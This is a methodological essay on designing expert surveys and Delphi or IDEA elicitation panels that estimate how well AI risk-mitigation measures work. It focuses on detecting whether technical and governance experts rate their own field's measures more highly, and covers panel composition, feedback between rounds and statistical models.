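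The figure of 10²⁵ operations comes from the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses systemic risks. The rewrite includes epidemics without AI because respondents may find it hard to say whether AI "caused" one, and because the ministry would want to prevent them all. Including them lowers the estimated efficacy of any measure that affects only AI. To find what share of the risk *added* by advanced AI a measure removes, organisers would also have to ask for the probability of an epidemic in a world without advanced AI.

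The regulator can block a release, but the question still leaves respondents to judge how often it would do so under pressure from a large company. That judgement draws on what governance experts know, so organisers may not want to remove it. They could instead ask about two versions of the law, one in which the regulator has discretion and one in which a failed test blocks the release automatically.

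The main drawback of the rewritten question is the time it takes to answer. It is more than 200 words long and covers one measure and one harm, whereas Uuk and colleagues collected 108 ratings from each person. Few experts would read 108 questions of this length. Organisers who want this much precision will have to study fewer measures or have each respondent rate only some of them.

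## Choosing respondents and deciding who rates what

Organisers have to decide whom to ask and, if each respondent rates only some of the measures, who rates which. The choice of respondents can determine which measures rank highest. In the invented table that introduced the own-field gap, technical and governance measures tie when both fields count equally. Technical measures lead by 28.3% to 25% if there are two technical experts for every governance expert, and governance measures lead by 30% to 26.7% if the ratio is reversed.

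A panel can become unbalanced without anyone intending it. If organisers invite 100 experts from each field, and 30% of the technical experts reply but only 15% of the governance experts do, the panel has two technical experts for every governance expert. Even a panel that is 60% technical gives technical measures a lead of two points, which a ministry might mistake for evidence that those measures work better. The simplest protection is to set a target of equal numbers and keep inviting people from the smaller group until it is met. Analysts can also reweight the answers afterwards, but both remedies require knowing each respondent's field.

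### Recording a respondent's field

A respondent's field could mean what she studied, what she works on now, what she publishes or who funds her, and these may not match. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning may now draft legislation, publish in both computer science and law journals, and hold a grant from an AI company. Her training affects what she knows, while her job and grant affect what she stands to gain. Organisers should therefore record all four and decide in advance which one defines her field in the main analysis. Current work seems the best choice, because it usually brings both familiarity with a field and a stake in it.

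Asking people what they are experts in doesn't separate the fields well. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 163 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency or interpretability, a largely technical subject, and 155 claimed expertise in governance failure. At least 46 people must have claimed both, and probably many more did. Choosing people by their publications can also mix fields. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found its respondents through papers in the AI sections of a preprint repository. Some of those papers were by social scientists who study AI, and others were by scientists from other fields who only use it.

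A better approach is to ask respondents what share of their working time over the past two years went to technical work, governance work and anything else. Organisers might count someone as technical if at least 70% of their time was technical, and put people with a more even split in a separate group. Assigning these people to one field would make the comparison less clear, because some of the "outsiders" would be rating their own work. The separate group's ratings are still useful, since few others know both kinds of measure well.

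Asking for this information just before people rate the measures might remind them which side they are on, so it seems safer to collect it when they register. The published results should include it. According to *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, a review of medical studies, deciding who is an expert is partly subjective, so it helps readers to know each panel member's area of expertise and years of experience.

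### Sorting measures into fields

A study also has to assign each measure to a field, and many measures don't fit neatly into one. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) sorted 831 measures from 13 documents into four categories. It put 12% under technical and security controls and 30% under governance and oversight. Most of the rest went under operational processes or transparency and accountability, two categories that engineers and policy specialists could both claim. Sixteen measures, such as "avoiding hype", fitted none of the four categories.

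Testing and auditing was the largest of the 23 subcategories, with 127 measures, and it overlapped with risk management, the engineering of safer models and outside access to them. Organisers have no settled list of categories to borrow, because other researchers are still revising them. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) adds four, based on how people responded to real AI incidents.

They can instead ask at least two people to label each measure independently as technical, governance or mixed, using the descriptions that respondents will read. Ideally, one coder comes from each field and a third from neither, in case coders claim the most promising measures for their own field. A language model can suggest labels, but people should make the decisions. When Saeri and colleagues tried using language models to build their list of measures, the models sometimes invented, merged or missed measures.

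Suppose two coders agree on 22 of 27 measures, or 81%. They would agree on some of these by chance. If each labels 10 measures technical, 10 governance and 7 mixed, chance alone would produce agreement on about 34%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between coders, adjusts for this:

kappa = (0.81 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = about 0.7

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. At 0.7 the labels are usable, but the coders should discuss the five measures they disagree about and label a measure "mixed" if they can't agree on its field.

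The coders have to finish labelling the measures before the ratings arrive, because a single label can change the result. Suppose technical and governance experts agree about every measure except audits, which governance experts rate 20 points higher. The own-field gap is 2 points if audits are one of five governance measures, and −2 points if they are one of five technical measures. An analyst who had already seen the ratings could therefore choose a label that made experts appear to favour their own field or the other one.

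The questionnaire should include mixed measures such as audits, because a ministry will want to know how well they work, but the main calculation of the gap should leave them out. The analyst can repeat the calculation with mixed measures counted as technical, and again with them counted as governance, to see whether the result still holds. Organisers could also split a mixed measure into parts, such as engineers' tests of a model and a regulator's power to block its release, but this only makes sense if each part could reduce the risk on its own.

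### Who rates which measures

There are three main ways to assign measures to respondents.

| Assignment | Time each person needs | Knowledge behind the ratings | Can it detect an own-field gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates everything | Most | High for own field, lower for others | Yes, with the fewest people |
| People rate only what they know | Less | Highest | No, because outsiders' ratings are missing |
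| Each person rates a random subset from all fields | As little as the organisers choose | High for own field, lower for others | Yes, with more people |

When everyone rates everything, the analyst can compare each person's ratings of their own field with their ratings of other fields. But rating everything is tiring, which may be why more than a quarter of the people who started the long survey by Uuk and colleagues didn't finish it. Uuk and colleagues suggest that some experts may also have felt unequipped to answer all of it because its scope was so wide. If so, the people who finished may have been more willing to judge other fields than those who dropped out.

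Letting people rate only what they know avoids this problem and saves time. In the Delphi study, it cut the number of severity ratings by roughly two-thirds, though some risks had far fewer raters than others. This approach suits surveys that rank measures within one field or estimate the size of a risk, but not comparisons between fields, because each measure's score would come mainly from specialists in its own field.

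An "I don't know" option can have a milder version of the same effect. Saeri and colleagues note that 26% of respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues chose it for enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risks. If most of the people who choose it are outsiders, the outsiders who still give ratings are unusually well informed or confident. Organisers could ask everyone for a best guess and, separately, how familiar they are with the measure. Some guesses will be poor, but the analyst can check whether the gap changes when the least familiar raters are left out.

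Giving each respondent a random subset of the questions shortens the questionnaire without letting people choose what to rate. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, according to its *FAQ*. The survey took about 15 minutes, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. The shorter questionnaire probably helped, but AI Impacts also paid respondents, so the completion rate can't be fairly compared with that of the survey by Uuk and colleagues.

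On average, 96% of the respondents who saw an ordinary question answered it. Some readers later saw that certain questions had few answers and assumed that many respondents had skipped them. Anyone who shows questions to random subsets of respondents should therefore publish how many people saw each question as well as how many answered it.

To compare fields, a survey should give each respondent equal numbers of technical and governance measures, and give each measure to equal numbers of respondents from each field. If the assignment is completely random, a few respondents will rate only measures from their own field, and a measure may get nearly all its ratings from specialists in its own field.

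Every expert should rate everything if the survey has up to about 20 short questions or if very few experts are available. With a longer list and more experts, it is better to give each expert a random subset. Organisers can also combine the two approaches by giving everyone the few measures the ministry is considering, plus a random selection of the others.

### How many people from each field

For each respondent, the analyst can subtract the average rating of the other field's measures from the average rating of their own. The own-field gap is the average of these differences within each field, averaged again across the two fields. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, a plausible but invented figure. With n₁ and n₂ people in the two fields, the standard error of the gap is

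½ × √(25²/n₁ + 25²/n₂)

With 25 people in each field, the standard error is ½ × √(25 + 25), or about 3.5 points. An estimate is statistically significant if it is at least 7 points, about twice the standard error. If the true gap is 10 points, about 80% of surveys this size would produce a significant estimate. Detecting a 5-point gap equally often would take four times as many people, or 100 from each field.

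The groups in the survey by Uuk and colleagues ranged from about 8 to 29 people. On the same assumptions, a comparison of two fields with 8 and 29 respondents would have a standard error of about 5 points and would detect a 10-point gap about half the time. With 8 respondents in each field, the standard error would be 6.25 points and the comparison would detect the gap at most about a third of the time. When it did, it would overestimate the gap, because only an estimate above 12 points would be significant.

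Random subsets increase the number of people needed, because an average of fewer ratings is less precise. Suppose respondents' real preferences for their own field have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each rating also contains random error with a standard deviation of 30. The table shows how many people are needed to keep the standard error at about 3.5, assuming the analysis adjusts for some measures being more popular than others.

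| Measures rated from each field | Standard deviation of the differences | People needed in each field |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 points | 25 |
| 4 | 29 points | 34 |
| 2 | 36 points | 52 |

Halving the questionnaire from 16 measures to 8 requires only nine more people in each field. Halving it again, to 4, requires another 18. Eight measures, four from each field, therefore looks like a reasonable compromise for detecting the gap. But each measure would get fewer ratings, so a survey that also has to rank individual measures would need more people.

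### Neutral raters

A *neutral rater*, someone who belongs to none of the fields whose measures are rated, can help show which field the gap comes from. The invented table alone can't show this. If neutral raters give both kinds of measure the same score, both fields appear to favour their own equally. If neutral raters score technical measures 10 points higher, as the technical experts do, the whole gap comes from the governance experts.

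That wouldn't prove that the governance experts are wrong. Neutral raters may rate technical measures higher because a filter is easier to picture than a licensing regime, or rate all the measures the same because they can't tell them apart. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists over forecasters for their Delphi study because they thought generalists lacked the knowledge to distinguish between 24 kinds of risk, though they acknowledge that forecasters might have given better-calibrated probabilities. Neutral raters therefore need detailed descriptions of the measures. Organisers should also check raters' backgrounds, since a forecaster who used to be a software engineer may not be neutral.

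Comparing one field with neutral raters also takes more people than measuring the overall gap. With 25 technical experts and 25 neutral raters, the standard error of the difference between them is about 7 points, so the survey would detect a 10-point difference less than a third of the time. Adding neutral raters helps, but with only 25 technical experts, the survey would detect that difference only about half the time even if the number of neutral raters were unlimited.

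### Who is invited, who declines and who drops out

To get 25 respondents from each field, organisers would have to invite about 100 people per field at the 25% response rate that Uuk and colleagues achieved, or about 170 at the 15% that AI Impacts reports. Response rates are hard to compare, though, because sources count respondents differently. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. AI Impacts gives the rate for the same survey as 4%, because only 5,318 people finished it and 4,260 were in the final analysis.

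Researchers can't always calculate a response rate for their whole panel. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts through channels they could track, and 163 of them took part. The other 40% or so of the panel came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues note that people who nominate themselves may be unusually worried about AI.

A low response rate biases the own-field gap only if the people who reply differ from the others in how much they favour their own field. If worried people reply more often and rate all measures higher by the same amount, the increase cancels out when one field's ratings are subtracted from the other's. But suppose that half the experts in each field rate their own measures 20 points higher than the other field's and the other half have no preference, so the true average gap is 10 points. If 30% of the first group reply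 and only 15% of the second, the measured gap will be about 13 points, and recruiting more people in the same way won't correct it.

The wording of the invitation can reduce this problem. AI Impacts described its topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, so few people could decide whether to take part based on their views about risk. An invitation to a survey of AI risk measures could similarly avoid naming audits, filters or bias between fields. AI Impacts also paid respondents, sent many reminders and looked up the backgrounds of people who didn't reply. It found that women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as invited researchers in general.

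According to the published figures from Uuk and colleagues, response rates by field ranged from about 20% among experts in democratic processes to 28% among CBRN experts. Rates varied more by seniority, with about 39% of junior experts and 19% of senior experts responding. If senior people are more attached to their fields, or know them better, the survey may have underestimated the gap between fields.

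Dropouts are easier to deal with. If each person sees the measures in a random order, those who stop halfway will have rated some from both fields, and the analyst can use their answers. Organisers can also work out how much the dropouts could have changed the results. AI Impacts calculated that even if the 5% who left were the researchers least concerned about AI, its median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster would still have been 5%. Such a worst-case calculation is much less reassuring when far more respondents leave, as in the survey by Uuk and colleagues.

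### Who counts as an expert

O'Donovan and colleagues have a more basic objection to the AI Impacts survey. They argue that it treated AI researchers as having privileged knowledge of AI's future, and that asking for probabilities hid how uncertain and divided the researchers are. Only about 3% of the researchers they asked named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, since someone can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, but it shows how much experts' apparent views depend on the question.

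AI Impacts concedes that researchers' forecasts are unreliable, but argues that policy decisions already rest on guesses about the future, and that guesses from many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to advise the government. This is a reasonable defence of asking AI researchers about AI, but a weaker one of asking them whether a licensing law would work. A survey that compares fields should therefore show in its published results which ratings came from people outside the relevant field.

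Some medical panels choose their experts by fixed rules. *Evaluating the Quality of Colorectal Cancer Care* describes a panel whose organisers advertised for members and chose 14 from 77 applicants, using criteria set in advance to cover the most relevant disciplines. They drew lots between equally qualified candidates and required every member to declare conflicts of interest in writing. The panel had three surgeons, but no radiation oncologist had applied, so the specialty's professional society nominated one to advise the panel. Organisers of an AI survey could ask a professional society to nominate people from a field with few respondents, though the society may nominate its most loyal members.

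According to *Prioritisation of quality indicators for elective perioperative care*, a Delphi study of care before and after surgery, people are more likely to accept the conclusions of a mixed panel, but the panel's members find it harder to agree.

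## Running the rounds of judgement

Experts who answer a questionnaire only once can't find out from the panel that they misread a question or that someone else knows something they don't. Organisers can help by running two or more rounds, in which experts answer privately, see how others answered and why, and then answer again. But experts may also change their answers just to fit in. The gap between two fields' answers can therefore shrink because experts learnt something or because those from the field with fewer panellists went along with the majority.

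### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

According to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), the *Delphi method* has four components: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers. In a typical Delphi study, experts never talk to each other and see only the organisers' summary, which can contain averages, individual estimates or arguments. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the average of the final round's answers as the group's judgement.

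The *IDEA protocol* ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a version of Delphi. Experts investigate the questions and make private estimates. They then see how their estimates compare with other people's, discuss the differences with a facilitator, and privately estimate again. An analyst combines the second set of estimates.

| | Typical Delphi study | IDEA protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | Two or more | Two |
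| Contact between experts | Only through the organisers' summaries | Summaries, then a discussion |
| Is consensus a goal? | Often | No |
| Final result | Statistical summary of the last round | Mathematical combination of the second estimates |

In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues cite evidence that adding a discussion to a standard Delphi process makes answers more accurate. They want experts to use the discussion to agree on what the questions mean, test each other's reasoning and share evidence.

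The discussion makes anonymity harder to keep. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA, scores stayed anonymous in both rounds, but anyone who defends a particular number in a meeting reveals that it is theirs. This matters because a panellist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise, as Bolger and Wright warn in *Improving the Delphi process*. A facilitator can reduce the problem by reading out the written reasons for high and low estimates without naming anyone.

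### From briefing to first estimate

Hemming and colleagues recommend starting with a meeting, usually by teleconference, to explain the purpose and go through the questions. Experts may then consult anyone except each other until the discussion. Practice questions help them get used to the format. These can be on unrelated topics, such as the weather or share prices, as long as the answers will soon be known.

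Organisers must also decide when to share evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives experts the full risk model and any helpful background before their first estimate. Hemming and colleagues prefer to withhold background data until the discussion, because experts may anchor on it, meaning they stay too close to the first number they see.

For a comparison between fields, it seems best to give experts the definitions and the descriptions of each measure from the start, but to hold back test results, case studies and earlier estimates until after the first round. Without the definitions and descriptions, experts will answer different questions. The first answers then show what each field believed beforehand, and the second show what changed once everyone had the same evidence. People from both fields should help choose that evidence, since a selection made only by engineers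 could shift the panel towards technical measures.

In IDEA, experts estimate the probability of a single event, such as the baseline risk, by giving the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. Giving the best guess last discourages them from fixing on it and adding a narrow range around it. For quantities, and sometimes for percentages such as efficacy, they also state how confident they are that the true value lies within their range.

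Analysts can use that confidence to put everyone's ranges on the same scale. Suppose an expert thinks audits remove 30% of a risk, with a range of 10% to 45%, and is 60% confident in the range. To convert this to an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60:

lower end = 30 − (30 − 10) × 80/60 = about 3%

upper end = 30 + (45 − 30) × 80/60 = 50%

Asking every expert for a range at a fixed level of confidence is simpler, but the ranges tend to be too narrow. Falconer and colleagues cite research in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% ranges contained the true value. Hemming and colleagues report that experts are less overconfident when they choose their own level of confidence and the analyst converts it.

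Experts should write a reason for each estimate as they make it. Experts from the other field can then check a reason such as "attackers will switch to open models", whereas from a bare 10% they can learn only that somebody disagrees.

### Nine experts and one ransomware model

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to estimate how much AI would help criminals. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and ran a panel of human experts for one, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

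The model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. It breaks the probability of success into steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code. Experts estimated the probability of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. For example, if three steps have probabilities of 80%, 50% and 60%, the attack has a 24% chance of succeeding.

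The experts had to estimate how these numbers would change as AI improved. For each part of the model, Murray and colleagues showed them five tasks of increasing difficulty from a test of AI's hacking skills and asked them to suppose an AI system could do each one. Ten parts with five tasks each made 50 questions. Each question required a best guess, a low and a high value, a level of confidence and a written reason, so one round could involve 200 numbers. To save time, the organisers left out any step that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time without AI.

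After the first round, superforecasters led an online workshop on the estimates and the reasons for them. The experts then revised their answers privately. Murray and colleagues write that such a process takes weeks or months.

Some answers were probably mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks. Organisers should look for such answers before the discussion and ask the experts whether they meant them. Otherwise a misreading by one or two people in a small field could look like a difference between fields.

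Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. They interpret a low correlation as a possible sign of over- or underconfidence. That may be fair when everyone has the same information, as they assume, but it would be unfair to a lone specialist on a mixed panel who has good reason to be confident that the majority is wrong.

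All nine experts worked in cybersecurity, so the study can't show what the rounds would do to a gap between fields.

### Splitting a measure's effect into steps

Organisers can divide the effect of a measure the way Murray and colleagues divided an attack. For example, a law that requires audits of AI models and lets a regulator block their release prevents an AI-assisted attack only if all four conditions in this table hold.

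| Condition, assuming the ones above it hold | Probability (invented figures) | Who probably knows most |
|---|---|---|
| The law covers the model the attacker would use | 80% | Governance experts |
| Auditors find the dangerous capability | 70% | Technical experts |
| The regulator blocks the release | 50% | Governance experts |
| The attacker can't get similar help elsewhere | 60% | Security experts |

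Multiplying the four probabilities gives an efficacy of about 17% against AI-assisted attacks. Estimating them separately means that an engineer can judge how often auditors find a dangerous capability without guessing how a regulator behaves, and nobody has to judge audits as a whole. Experts who disagree about the law can also see which condition they disagree about.

However, small errors compound. If every specialist overestimates their own part by a fifth, the result is 35%, about twice what it should be. The list of conditions may also be incomplete. This one leaves out the possibility that the law deters a company from training a dangerous model at all.

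Splitting also multiplies the number of questions. Ten measures with four conditions each would need 40 answers per round. Hemming and colleagues recommend at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, so each round would take an expert two or three days. Organisers can shorten the rounds by letting experts skip what they don't know, as *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* did in an IDEA study of African wildlife. But a few experts from each field should answer every question, so analysts can compare specialists with outsiders.

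Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates for their nine models, so they also tried having a language model answer as five different cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates for the ransomware model were on average within 6% of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also differed less from one another than the human experts. This might reflect real agreement, or it might mean that five descriptions of experts don't produce five independent opinions, in which case a simulated panel would be a poor way to study differences between fields.

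### When reasons don't close the gap

If a gap between experts' judgements comes from missing knowledge, it should shrink when they share their reasons, for example when governance experts tell engineers how well incident reporting worked in aviation. But experts don't always change their judgements much when they receive new information.

*Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (Whitehead and Curtis, 2022) describes two examples from geology. In the first, six experts estimated the position of the top of an oil and gas reservoir, then received much more data and tried again. Two didn't change their estimates, and the other four made only minimal changes. In the second, seven experts judged which of five models best described groundwater near a proposed nuclear waste site. They had a month to study the models, received training on common biases and had a chance to discuss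 the evidence, but still reached distinctly different opinions.

Whitehead and Curtis also describe an experiment in which 412 people interpreted an artificial image of rock layers whose true structure the researchers knew. Only 21% identified the correct geological setting. For most specialties, people's answers correlated with what they worked on. One student of salt formations, for example, saw a body of salt. These interpreters had no stake in the answer, so they probably saw what they were used to seeing. AI specialists may also notice the problems that their own measures solve, and reasons from experts in another field may do little to change that.

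### How an average can pull a minority

The ratings can also converge without anyone hearing a reason. Suppose the invented ratings that introduced the own-field gap came from a panel with eight technical experts for every two governance experts. Each expert sees only the panel's average and moves their rating halfway towards it.

| Mean rated efficacy (invented figures) | Technical measures | Governance measures |
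|---|---|---|
| Technical experts, first round | 30% | 20% |
| Governance experts, first round | 25% | 35% |
| Panel average that everyone sees | 29% | 23% |
| Technical experts, second round | 29.5% | 21.5% |
| Governance experts, second round | 27% | 29% |

The own-field gap falls from 10 points to 5, although the experts have learnt nothing about the measures. Governance experts lower their rating of governance measures by 6 points. Technical experts raise theirs by only 1.5 points, because the panel's average was already close to their view.

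When the fields are weighted equally, the two kinds of measure tie in the first round, but technical measures lead by 28.25% to 25.25% in the second. An analyst who has only the second-round answers can't recover the tie by weighting the fields equally, because the majority has already influenced the minority's ratings.

If everyone instead saw each field's average separately and moved halfway towards the midpoint between them, the tie would survive because the larger field would no longer have more influence. But the gap would still halve because people were conforming, not because they had heard any new reason.

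### Experiments on feedback

*Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) compared two kinds of feedback in three Delphi surveys about surgery. Patients and health professionals rated how important it was to measure certain outcomes in trials, or to tell patients certain things before an operation. Before the second round, half of them, chosen at random, saw only their own group's scores, and the other half saw both groups' scores separately. The table shows how often patients and professionals then agreed on whether to keep an item.

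| Survey | Saw only their own group's scores | Saw both groups' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer surgery | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 65% | 78% |

Agreement was higher in all three surveys when people saw both groups' scores. The differences are less precise than they look, because the one for breast reconstruction comes from four of 34 items and the two percentages for oesophageal surgery cover different numbers of items.

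The feedback contained scores but no reasons. In the colorectal survey, patients had given passing blood an average importance of 7 out of 9, and professionals had given it 5. In the second round, 79% of patients who saw only patients' scores rated it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals'. The patients may have been deferring sensibly to people with medical training, or conforming. People's ratings didn't always move towards the other group's. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed higher than patients did, yet patients who saw the professionals' scores were then less likely to call it essential than patients who didn't.

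*A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* (MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, 2018) found no such benefit in a survey about prostate cancer. Agreement was 92% among people who saw only their own group's scores, 90% among those who saw both groups' scores separately, and 84% among those who saw a single combined score, although a combined score might be expected to produce the most conformity. MacLennan and colleagues suggest that agreement was already too high for feedback to make much difference. They may be right, but patients and professionals in the breast reconstruction survey also agreed on 91% of items at the start, and feedback seemed to matter there.

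In *The Effect of Panel Membership and Feedback on Ratings* (Campbell, Hann and colleagues, 1999), family doctors and health care managers rated 240 possible indicators of the quality of care. Managers gave significantly higher ratings than doctors. Participants who saw the whole panel's combined scores were influenced by the other profession in the second round.

These experiments show that scores alone can change people's ratings, but not that they always do. None of them involved estimates of efficacy, and they can't show whether people who changed their ratings became more accurate, because there is no correct answer to how important an outcome is. Brookes and colleagues also mention an experiment that gave some participants only reasons and others both reasons and summary statistics. The two groups changed their answers by similar amounts, but those who saw only reasons agreed less afterwards.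 Some of the agreement in Delphi studies may therefore come from seeing the summary statistics.

### What to show experts and what to keep

Organisers should show each field's results and reasons separately, as Brookes and colleagues recommend for patients and professionals. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing outcomes for medical trials, points out that a single summary hides disagreement between groups. In *A Core Outcome Set for Family-Centered Care in Neonatal Intensive Care Settings*, participants saw the spread of scores and each group's average before they rated again. Organisers of an AI panel could show the same information and add the main reasons from each field, including those for unusual estimates. If a field has only two or three panel members, the organisers may have to leave out its individual estimates to protect anonymity.

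Labelling the results by field might encourage people to side with their own field. If the panel is large enough, organisers can test this by showing the labels to a random half. They can also show some people only the reasons and others both the reasons and the numbers, to find out how much of the change in judgements between rounds is due to the numbers.

Organisers should keep everyone's first-round answers and publish them, without names, alongside the final ones. The report should give each field's average in both rounds and the number of people who changed their answers. In the invented example, it would show that governance experts moved four times as far as technical experts on governance measures. This wouldn't prove that the governance experts conformed, since the technical experts may have had the better arguments. Organisers should therefore ask anyone who changes an estimate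 which argument or evidence persuaded them.

The comparison should include only people who answered in both rounds. In the surveys by Brookes and colleagues, between 11% and 26% of participants dropped out after the first round, and earlier research suggests that people with minority opinions are more likely to leave. If the governance experts who most favour licensing leave, their field's average rating of licensing will fall even if nobody changes their mind.

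### Why agreement is not accuracy

A second round can bring a panel's estimate closer to the truth. Hemming and colleagues describe a group that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The average estimate was 10.16 in the first round and 0.32 after discussion, and the true figure was 0.14. But only three experts changed their estimates, and all but one of the group had started at 0.50 or below. The discussion mainly corrected one extreme answer, which would have had little effect on the first-round median.

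Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones in a study of natural resource management, and that discussion and revision improved the estimates further. They could measure this because they had true values to compare the estimates with. Organisers have no such values for AI safeguards against catastrophe, so they can see whether experts agree more after discussion but can't check whether the estimates have become more accurate. Experts who read the same misleading test result may all move towards the same wrong answer.

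Convergence can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose nine experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, which gives their average a standard error of 5. If the experts all move their estimates towards the average after seeing it, the standard deviation might fall to 6 and the standard error to 2, even though they have no new information. The first-round spread is then a better guide to the panel's uncertainty.

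A rule that declares consensus at a set level of agreement has a similar weakness. *Sample records for delphi consensus study* summarises a review which found that Delphi studies most commonly defined consensus as a percentage of people agreeing, with a median threshold of 75%. A panel of 18 technical experts and six governance experts could reach that threshold without any governance expert agreeing.

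## Detecting an own-field gap and finding its cause

The formula that gave a 10-point gap for the invented table needs a complete set of averages. Real surveys rarely provide one, because some people skip questions and others see only a random subset of the measures. An engineer whose subset includes the best filters will rate technical measures highly without favouring her field. Analysts can allow for this by fitting a model to the individual ratings.

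### A model of a single rating

The basic model splits the rating that person *i* gives measure *j* into five parts:

rating = overall mean + generosity of *i* + general standing of *j* + *d* × (1 if *j* is from *i*'s field, otherwise 0) + error

*Generosity* is how much higher or lower a person rates measures than other people do. *General standing* is how much higher or lower everyone rates a measure than other measures. The own-field gap, *d*, is the extra that a measure gets from people in its own field. The overall mean is the rating that an outsider of average generosity would give a measure of average standing. The error is whatever remains, such as a slip or one person's unusual view of one measure.

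In the invented table, the overall mean is 22.5%. Technical experts' generosity is −2.5 points and governance experts' is +2.5 points. Both kinds of measure have the same standing, and *d* is 10.

| Invented figures | Technical measures | Governance measures |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts | 22.5 − 2.5 + 0 + 10 = 30 | 22.5 − 2.5 + 0 = 20 |
| Governance experts | 22.5 + 2.5 + 0 = 25 | 22.5 + 2.5 + 0 + 10 = 35 |

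The overall mean is lower than the table's average of 27.5% because half of the ratings include the extra 10 points.

Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, fitted models of this kind to 239,521 ratings that 12,649 scientists gave to biomedical papers. Differences in the judges' generosity accounted for 26% of the variation in ratings, and differences between the papers for only 18%. Judges rated papers from their own country 0.06 points higher on a scale from 1 to 3. With so much data, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to matter. An analyst should therefore report the size of *d* and its margin of error, not only whether it is statistically significant.

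In their most detailed model, almost half of the variation came from differences in how much weight judges gave to features of a paper, such as a new finding or a technical advance. Such preferences can look like favouritism if a whole field shares them. If governance experts like any measure that has legal force, they will rate most governance measures higher, and the basic model will count this as part of *d*. To check for this, the analyst needs to include some technical measures with legal force, such as compulsory filtering, and add a term to the model for whether a measure has legal force.

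### Why people and measures both vary

Analysts usually treat both the respondents and the measures as samples from larger groups. Fifty experts who rate 16 measures produce 800 ratings, but these aren't independent, because an engineer who rates generously raises all 16 of their own ratings. The 16 measures are also only some of those a ministry might consider.

The own-field gap may differ from measure to measure. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) applies a related model to ratings of clinical performance. Two raters were clearly stricter than the others on one item, and at least one of them did not show this pattern on the other items. If experts' attachment to their own measures is equally uneven, a few measures can produce most of the overall gap.

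If the gap has a standard deviation of 12 points across measures, averaging over 16 measures leaves a standard error of 12/√16, or 3 points, however many people answer. Sampling 25 people from each field contributes a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the total is √(3.5² + 3²), or about 4.6 points. To generalise beyond the 16 measures, an analyst should therefore let *d* vary between measures as well as between people, or the estimate will look more precise than it is.

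### Agreement scales

The basic model treats a rating as a number that can go up or down by 10 points. This suits percentages but not answers such as "Agree" and "Strongly agree", because the distance between two answers is unknown and nobody can answer above the top one. An *ordinal* model assumes that each respondent has an underlying opinion on a continuous scale and gives a higher answer once that opinion passes a cutpoint. The underlying opinion is the sum of generosity, standing and *d*, and *d* describes a change in the odds of a higher answer.

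Suppose being from a measure's own field doubles the odds that an expert agrees it works. Then 67% of insiders will agree if 50% of outsiders do, and 95% will if 90% of outsiders do. The same strength of preference produces a gap of 17 points for the first measure and 5 for the second. In a survey where nearly everyone agrees with nearly everything, such as the one by Schuett and colleagues, comparing percentages could therefore miss a strong preference.

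When Ward and colleagues refitted their simplest model as an ordinal one, the results barely changed. But that model had no term for whether the judge and the paper came from the same field, so the check doesn't show whether using an ordinal model would change the estimated own-field gap.

### Which field has the larger preference

The model so far assumes that both fields add the same extra when rating their own measures. If the extra can differ, two fields' ratings can't show how large it is in each, because the invented table has only four averages and the model now has five unknowns: the overall mean, the difference in generosity between the fields, the difference in standing between the two kinds of measure, and an extra for each field.

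Let *q* be how much higher the general standing of technical measures is than that of governance measures. Subtracting each group's rating of governance measures from its rating of technical measures removes its generosity and leaves two equations:

technical experts: *q* + technical extra = 30 − 20 = 10

governance experts: *q* − governance extra = 25 − 35 = −10

Two equations can't fix three unknowns. Every row below fits the table exactly.

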